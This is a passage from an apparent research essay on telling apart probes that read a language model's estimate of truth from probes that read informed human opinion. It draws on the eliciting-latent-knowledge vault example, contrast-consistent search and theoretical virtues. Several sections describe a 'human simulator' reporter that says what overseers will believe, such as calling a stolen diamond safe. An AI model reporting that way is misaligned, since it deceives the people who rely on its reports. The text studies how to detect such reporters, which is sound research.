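Like B, B′ matters for linear probes only if the model represents it. If Burns's conjecture that models have only a few truth-like features is right, the series of better-informed rivals soon ends. Training text contains what experts think now, but not what they would think after another ten years of research, so a model is less likely to have a separate feature for those later opinions. If the model did estimate them, it would mostly have to estimate what the research would find, and the result would be close to T.

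Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if it had a possible counterexample. Their argument shows that richer data cannot guarantee a probe that reads T, but not that probes trained on richer data would usually read B′.

But Burns's conjecture is untested for models that know more than people. Models learn from text by schoolchildren, students and specialists, and may represent several levels of expertise to predict what each would write. Labels from specialists would then rule out all but the highest level.

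### Keeping every candidate

If researchers can't choose between the probes using any available label, they can keep both and report a verdict only when the probes agree. Daniels and colleagues also suggest keeping a whole set of classifiers to estimate uncertainty better. Researchers would report verdicts on 70 of the 100 uncheckable statements and flag the other 30. If T is right about all 100, all 70 verdicts are correct.

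Averaging the probes' scores would lose some of this information. If one probe gives a statement 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the average is 0.55, the same as if both had given it an uncertain score of 0.55.

Declining to choose resembles constructive empiricism, but it gives up more here because people want a truth probe for its verdicts. The probe could correct informed opinion only on the 30 flagged statements. On the other 70, it gives the answer that well-informed people would have given anyway. The flags do add information, since they show which informed opinions the model may contain evidence against.

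The share of U on which all the candidates agree falls quickly as rivals are added. Suppose that each rival differs from T on 30% of U, independently of the others. All the candidates then agree on 70% of U with one rival, 34% with three, and only 8% with seven. Burns would have considered a list of eight candidates, T and seven rivals, manageable.

A cautious vault owner could accept a plan only if every reporter answers that the diamond will be safe. This protects the diamond as long as one reporter is a direct translator with correct information about what will happen, but with many reporters the owner might reject nearly every plan, including good ones. Rejecting every plan may also leave the vault undefended. Similarly, a doctor who has to treat a patient today must choose a drug even if the probes give different answers about which is better.

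A system could instead refer difficult cases to a supervisor who knows more. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent can learn to run to the end and ignore the coin. Letting the agent ask for help consistently improved its performance. But when its internal state was used to decide when to ask, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin.

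Keeping every candidate fails in a similar way if T is not among them. Suppose a search for truth-like features returns B and two close variants. They agree on almost all of U, so researchers flag almost nothing, and about 30 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The agreement makes the verdicts look more reliable than they are. Stanford's worry about unconceived alternatives applies here, except that people have thought of T but have not found it in the model.

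Adding more candidates may not help. With several thousand activations for each statement, a linear probe can usually fit any assignment of true and false to 1,000 statements. It could match all 900 trusted labels and still produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of verdicts on the 100 statements in U. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proved that requiring candidates to differ is not enough to find a good one. For 100 statements, the result allows 199 candidates that are each right at most half the time, even though any two of them disagree on at least half of the statements.

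Their image experiments are consistent with this. Increasing the number of candidates from two to five brought no meaningful improvement, whereas replacing the best pretrained network with the second best reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. For probes, this suggests that the choice of model and layer may matter more than the number of candidates, since a probe can find T only where it is easy to read from the activations.

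One way to discover that T is missing is to test the candidates on newly settled statements. Suppose that evidence overturns informed opinion on five statements, and every candidate had misclassified all five. If T classifies 80% of separating statements correctly and its errors are independent, the probability that it would misclassify all five is about 1 in 3,000. Either T is not among the candidates, or the model encodes less knowledge of these subjects than the researchers assumed.

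## Simplicity and other theoretical virtues as tie-breakers

New evidence can take years to arrive, and researchers who keep every candidate have no answer where the candidates differ. They could instead choose between T and B for some reason other than the labels, which means giving up premise P3. Scientists do something similar when two theories fit the data equally well and they choose the one that is simpler or explains more. Philosophers call simplicity and explanatory power theoretical virtues, and they disagree about whether a theory that has them is more likely to be true.

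### Whether virtues indicate truth

In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new discoveries). He thought scientists share these values but interpret and weigh them differently, so two careful people could apply the same list and choose different theories. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, adds that Kuhn did not regard these qualities as signs of truth, because he did not think science moves closer to the truth over time.

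Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism leads to a similar view. It treats every virtue other than fit with observation as pragmatic, meaning that it gives us a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. A linear probe may likewise be worth using because it takes little compute and is easy to inspect. But people want a truth probe for its outputs on U, and these advantages don't make those outputs correct.

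Realists reply that the virtues are evidence. Schindler, whom Tulodziecki discusses, argues that a theory with all five standard virtues is likely to be true. By Bayes' rule, a virtue is evidence for a theory if true theories have it more often than false ones do. If 90% of true theories and 30% of their false rivals are fruitful, finding that a theory is fruitful triples the odds that it is true. If the rivals are fruitful just as often, the odds don't change.

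Tulodziecki tests the realist reply on a nineteenth-century dispute about cholera. Supporters of the miasma theory blamed vapours from rotting matter in the air, while John Snow, a London physician, blamed contaminated water. Both sides explained a great deal. Snow could explain why most workers at a brewery in the middle of an outbreak escaped the disease, since they drank malt liquor and the brewery had its own well. The miasma theory explained why cholera was worse in hot weather and in crowded, badly ventilated places, and why quarantines failed to stop it.

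Both theories also made successful predictions. William Farr, a leading statistician who accepted the miasma theory, found an equation for how cholera deaths fall with elevation. Later figures matched it closely, but the theory was false. Low ground probably had more cholera because sewage contaminated the drinking water there, so bad water and supposedly bad air went together, much as T and B do in C. Snow found a district of London where two companies supplied water to neighbouring households, one from a cleaner part of the Thames. These households had the same air but different water, so their death rates could separate the two theories, though experts still took years to agree.

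Since both sides had the virtues, Tulodziecki denies that they generally indicate truth. On her Epistemic Labour View, a virtue counts in a theory's favour only when it helps scientists achieve one of their current aims, such as identifying a cause or unifying two fields. A theory that fairies move the tides would be simple and could also cover ocean currents and the weather, but it would not help anyone predict the tides on a complicated coastline. Scientists therefore have to determine empirically, case by case, whether a virtue can break a tie.

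We want probes to give correct verdicts on U, so a virtue like simplicity helps only if features that track the truth have it more often than features that track informed opinion. Whether they do depends partly on how language models learn, which makes the question easier to answer than whether nature is simple.

### Simplicity and description length

The labels don't change the odds between T and B, so if simplicity sets the starting odds, it also sets the final odds. A standard method gives each hypothesis a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. If T's shortest description is ten bits shorter than B's, the odds in favour of T are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1.

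The length of a description depends on the language, as "grue" showed. Suppose a language has a short word for "true" but none for "accepted by informed people". A speaker could give B's verdicts on the 100 uncheckable statements by saying that they match the truth except on 30 statements, and then listing those 30. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 statements from 100, so the list takes about 85 bits. In a language that has a word only for informed opinion, a speaker needs the same list to describe T. The odds are therefore 2⁸⁵ to 1 in favor of T in the first language and in favor of B in the second. A rule for when informed people go wrong might be shorter than the list, but it would shorten the longer description in both languages.

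In most applications this matters less. Any general-purpose programming language can run a translator for any other, so the lengths that two languages assign to a hypothesis differ by at most the length of a translator. Enough data favouring one hypothesis will outweigh this fixed difference. Labels from C favour neither T nor B, so no number of them can outweigh it.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave simplicity a different justification in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). They argued that a flexible hypothesis tends to fit the random noise in the data and therefore predicts new data less well. Using a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, they estimated the predictive accuracy of a family of curves as

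log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − k,

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that this curve gives to the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two parameters and a cubic curve has four, so the cubic gets a better score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2. This reasoning does not assume that nature is simple.

Akaike's formula assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old. For a truth probe, that means more statements from C, and a probe that reads B classifies all of those correctly. The formula would not favour either probe anyway, because both fit the labels and all linear probes on the same layer have the same number of weights.

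One could also use the model's activations as the language in which simplicity is measured. The simplest probe is then the one with the smallest weights, which reads whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. But in a model that learned to predict what people write, informed opinion may well be more prominent than truth.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann found a related limit on inferring what a person wants from what they do. The same behaviour fits a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly those things, a person who wants nothing and acts out of habit, and a person who wants the opposite and always chooses badly. They proved that such explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The sensible explanation, a mix of ordinary preferences and ordinary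 biases, is probably more complicated, so an observer who preferred simplicity would not choose it.

Experts' writing combines facts and errors, much as behaviour combines preferences and biases. A model could predict the writing by representing the facts and the ways experts go wrong, or by representing only the experts' opinions. Representing only the opinions may be simpler. The facts would be worth representing separately if they helped to predict something else, such as the reported result of an experiment that surprised the experts.

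### Penalties on how a reporter works

Christiano and colleagues looked for a tie-breaker in the way a reporter computes its answers. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so even a small penalty would decide between them if it were larger for the simulator. The team considered several penalties and found a possible counterexample to each.

A penalty on complexity might favor a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to specify what each human concept corresponds to in the predictor. But the human model has a fixed size, and the translator may have to grow with the predictor. The translator needs only a short rule to count the people in a room if the predictor represents solid objects, but if it represents atoms or fields, the translator must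 first reconstruct the people from them. With a large enough predictor, the simulator could be simpler than the translator, even for a reporter that answers only one kind of question.

A penalty on computing time is meant to favor the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator must work through a chain of human reasoning to answer even one question. This advantage could persist as predictors grow, but it disappears if the reasoning needed in training is easy. Adding hard problems helps only if the translator can solve them with little computation, and some, such as decrypting a message, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the others, and they left open whether a carefully designed set of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

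They also considered penalizing reporters that use results from late in the predictor's computation. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happened, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the camera will show the rip.

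But sometimes the predictor can establish what people will believe before it establishes what is true. If a careful robber disables the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond, the predictor can already tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be stolen. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is would finish sooner than the translator. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours the bad reporter.

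Another penalty would apply to reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator interprets one predictor's internal variables, and would produce nonsense with another's. The simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. But a simulator could store a description of its own predictor and give nonsense answers with all others. If the predictor follows simple rules, as a simulation of physics might, the description would take little space to store.

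Penalties on complexity and time cannot separate two linear probes on the same layer, because both probes have the same number of weights and do the same kind of calculation. But researchers can still choose between layers, and the penalty on late results favors the earliest layer at which a probe works. Mallen and colleagues used a similar rule with some success, and Jayabahu's probes reversed only in later layers.

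In both of those experiments, the rival to truth was the answer the model was about to give, which a model has to compute in its late layers. A model need not compute informed opinion that late. On questions that no text discusses, it may compute B from T, so T would appear in an earlier layer and the earliest-layer rule would favour T. On questions where texts report what experts think, it may infer T from B, so B would appear first and the rule would favour B.

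### Consistency

Contrast-consistent search, the method that Burns and colleagues proposed, chooses a probe for its consistency. For each question, let p⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" statement and p⁻ the probability that it gives to the "no" statement. Training makes the following loss as small as it can, summed over all questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would also make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 add 0.25 to the loss for each question, while 0.9 and 0.1 add 0.01.

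Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not special in satisfying these conditions. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Substituting these values gives

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0.

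The loss is as low as possible although the probe has nothing to do with the answers.

They also proved that one can turn any probe into a classifier for any other property, without changing its loss, by replacing both p⁺ and p⁻ with one minus their value wherever the probe gives an unwanted answer. This result uses a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. The proofs allow probes of any form, but a linear probe can detect only features present in the activations. The feature it finds then depends on the model, the prompt and the training method, and the loss does not ensure that this feature is truth.

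Farquhar and colleagues tested which features contrast-consistent search finds. In one experiment, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, processed film reviews, and they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews as positive or negative. The other two methods reliably detected the added word instead, and contrast-consistent search did so perfectly from many of its random starting points.

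Another experiment is closer to the choice between T and B. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, then stated a randomly chosen opinion as hers. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. But the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the one in the prompt's proposed answer.

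They therefore tried a version in which Alice did not state an opinion on the text in question. The model had to choose the topic of a text after reading examples in which Alice answered incorrectly when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism, and correctly otherwise. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting point. All the probes from this search did well on the other topics. The other two methods usually gave the correct answer.

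Ordinary logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. For instance, the labels could rule out the added word because it matched the sentiment only half the time. But correct labels from C would always match B.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that better consistency tests would solve the problem. They expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because these help predict text on the internet. Such beliefs are also consistent under negation. This contradicts Burns's conjecture that a model contains only a few truth-like features. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the prompts made Alice's opinion important, don't show how many such features a model keeps permanently.

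Informed opinion might still be less coherent than truth when statements combine. Suppose that three specialists judge whether a new drug is effective and whether it is safe:

| | Effective | Safe | Effective and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Specialist 2 | yes | no | no |
| Specialist 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each specialist is consistent, but most accept each part and most reject the combination. If B tracks what most informed people would say, it can therefore violate a rule of logic that always holds for the facts, namely that a combination is true when all its parts are true. Researchers could check for such violations on U without labels.

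The test must use probabilities, because T can fail a test of yes-or-no verdicts too. If the model gives each part a probability of 0.7 and treats them as independent, the combination has a probability of 0.49, so T's verdict is also yes for both parts and no for the combination. But B can pass a test that uses probabilities. If B tracks the share of specialists who agree, its values are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are possible probabilities for the two parts and their combination, because an average of coherent opinions is always coherent.

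Individual informed people can also be incoherent, as physicists are when they accept both relativity and quantum mechanics. But T is only a model's estimate of the truth, so it too may contain undetected contradictions between fields. A coherent probe may also be wrong, since a mistaken theory, such as miasma theory, can be consistent. If one of two probes breaks the rules of probability much more often than the other on the same statements, that is some evidence against it, but if both are coherent, coherence does not decide between them.

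Christiano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reporters. They suggested comparing answers across many situations, which would make a human simulator's job harder because it normally considers each situation separately. They suspected that a bad reporter could always find some consistent set of false answers, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but they thought finding one might take more computation than answering honestly. This difference does not help with linear probes, because a probe that reads B needs no extra computation to be consistent and has whatever coherence B has.

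### Scope

The scope of a theory is the range of things it covers, and a probe's scope is the range of subjects on which a single direction works. Continental drift is a favourable case for treating scope as a sign of truth. Alfred Wegener's 1915 theory connected fossils, rock formations and traces of ancient climates on different continents. According to Tulodziecki, scientists who wanted a general account of the Earth admired this range, while specialists complained that the theory explained little in detail and gave no plausible reason for the continents to move. The broader theory turned out to be right, but its supporters eventually had magnetic measurements of rocks as well, so scope was not their only argument.

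A probe with wide scope is less likely to depend on clues specific to one subject, such as features that help only with the locations of cities. Some truth probes carry over from one task to another, although others fail. But B works on every checkable subject that T does, because the two give the same verdicts there.

In U, scope could even favour B. T exists only for questions on which the model has computed an answer, while B can exist wherever informed people have an opinion. For example, a model might have learned that geologists accept a claim about the Earth's core but have no independent basis for judging it. On questions about which nobody has an opinion, T can give a confident answer and B cannot. If researchers prefer the probe that gives clear answers on the most subjects, their choice would therefore depend on how many open questions they include.

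### Which feature the model uses

A good explanation identifies what produces an effect. Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the activations along the feature's direction and seeing how the output changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes along directions for a character's beliefs affected the output, whereas Jayabahu found almost no effect along the direction of a probe for the secret bit.

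T and B should affect different outputs, even for checkable statements. For example, suppose engineers have confirmed the statement "This bridge can carry 20 tonnes". Pushing T towards "false" should make the model more likely to predict that the bridge will collapse under a 20-tonne lorry, while pushing B towards "false" should make it more likely to predict that engineers will put up a sign with a lower limit. C contains no statements that are true but rejected by informed people. However, researchers could create that combination inside the model by changing one feature and leaving the other alone, without needing any labels from U.

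The two effects may be hard to separate. If the model computes B from T, pushing T will also change what it predicts engineers will do. A model that learned from text may also predict a collapse by predicting what a newspaper would report, which depends on what people notice and believe. If a probe reads a mixture of T and B, both predictions will change. Altered activations may also differ from any that the model normally produces, so the model's response to them may be weak evidence of how it usually works.

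Several different explanations can all get perfect results on causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every part that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a combination of simple logical steps.

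They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry out each one. They counted a match as perfect if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. After discarding matches contained in larger ones, they still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

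As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Some of the explanations may differ less than these figures suggest. Méloux and colleagues compare them to two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions, which Norton would probably regard as one theory in two notations. The networks are also toy models, and training them on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model performs many more tasks, which might constrain it further. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to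 disappear at larger scale must show why.

Choosing between T and B is a narrower task than searching for every possible algorithm, because researchers already have two explanations in mind, and these predict different results when someone changes the relevant feature. But the results with small networks suggest that one explanation could correctly predict the effects of a few interventions without ruling out a third feature with similar effects.

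In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness from a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. In a companion paper, they use explanatory virtues to evaluate methods for interpreting networks.

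For a probe, this standard means tracing how the model computes the feature that the probe reads. In the vault example, researchers would look for earlier features that represent the diamond's location and what the camera shows. They would then change the location while holding the picture fixed. The probe is more likely to read T if its score changes with the location, and B if its score still matches the picture. This evidence is a better reason than simplicity or scope to expect correct verdicts on U, because how a model computes a feature determines the feature's value on new statements.

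Researchers would still have to interpret the earlier features correctly, however, and a feature that seems to represent the diamond's location could instead represent where people would think the diamond is. They might check this using locations that people can verify, but they would face the original problem again, because the two interpretations agree in those cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let a network handle new cases. If that conjecture fails for a model's reasoning about difficult subjects, tracing the computation would help least with statements about those subjects, which are the ones that matter most.

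### Weighing virtues against one another

Different virtues may favour different probes. One probe might work at an earlier layer, while another covers more subjects. Tulodziecki argues that this difficulty remains even if every virtue is evidence of truth. Theories can have different virtues, or the same ones to different degrees, and philosophers have no agreed scale for comparing them. For example, supporters and opponents of continental drift both valued agreement with other theories, but they disagreed about which theories mattered most.

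Researchers can build such a scale for probes, because they can create many models in which they know both the truth and its rival. Suppose they build 40 test cases, each with one probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks something else. If the probe that works at the earlier layer is the right one in 30 cases, the odds favour it by 3 to 1. If the more coherent probe is right in 24 cases, the odds favour it by 1.5 to 1. When the two virtues favour different probes and their errors are independent, the odds favour the earlier-layer probe by 3/1.5, or 2 to 1.

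A record of this kind would turn a virtue into ordinary evidence and so meet Tulodziecki's demand for an empirical case. The strength of that evidence would depend on how closely the rivals in the test cases resembled informed belief. Bob's mistakes in the models of Mallen and colleagues came from a rule that fine-tuning added at the end of training, so an early layer might easily be free of them. The beliefs of Darwin's contemporaries would be a better test, because a model learns about them from the same kind of text that teaches it what experts believe today.
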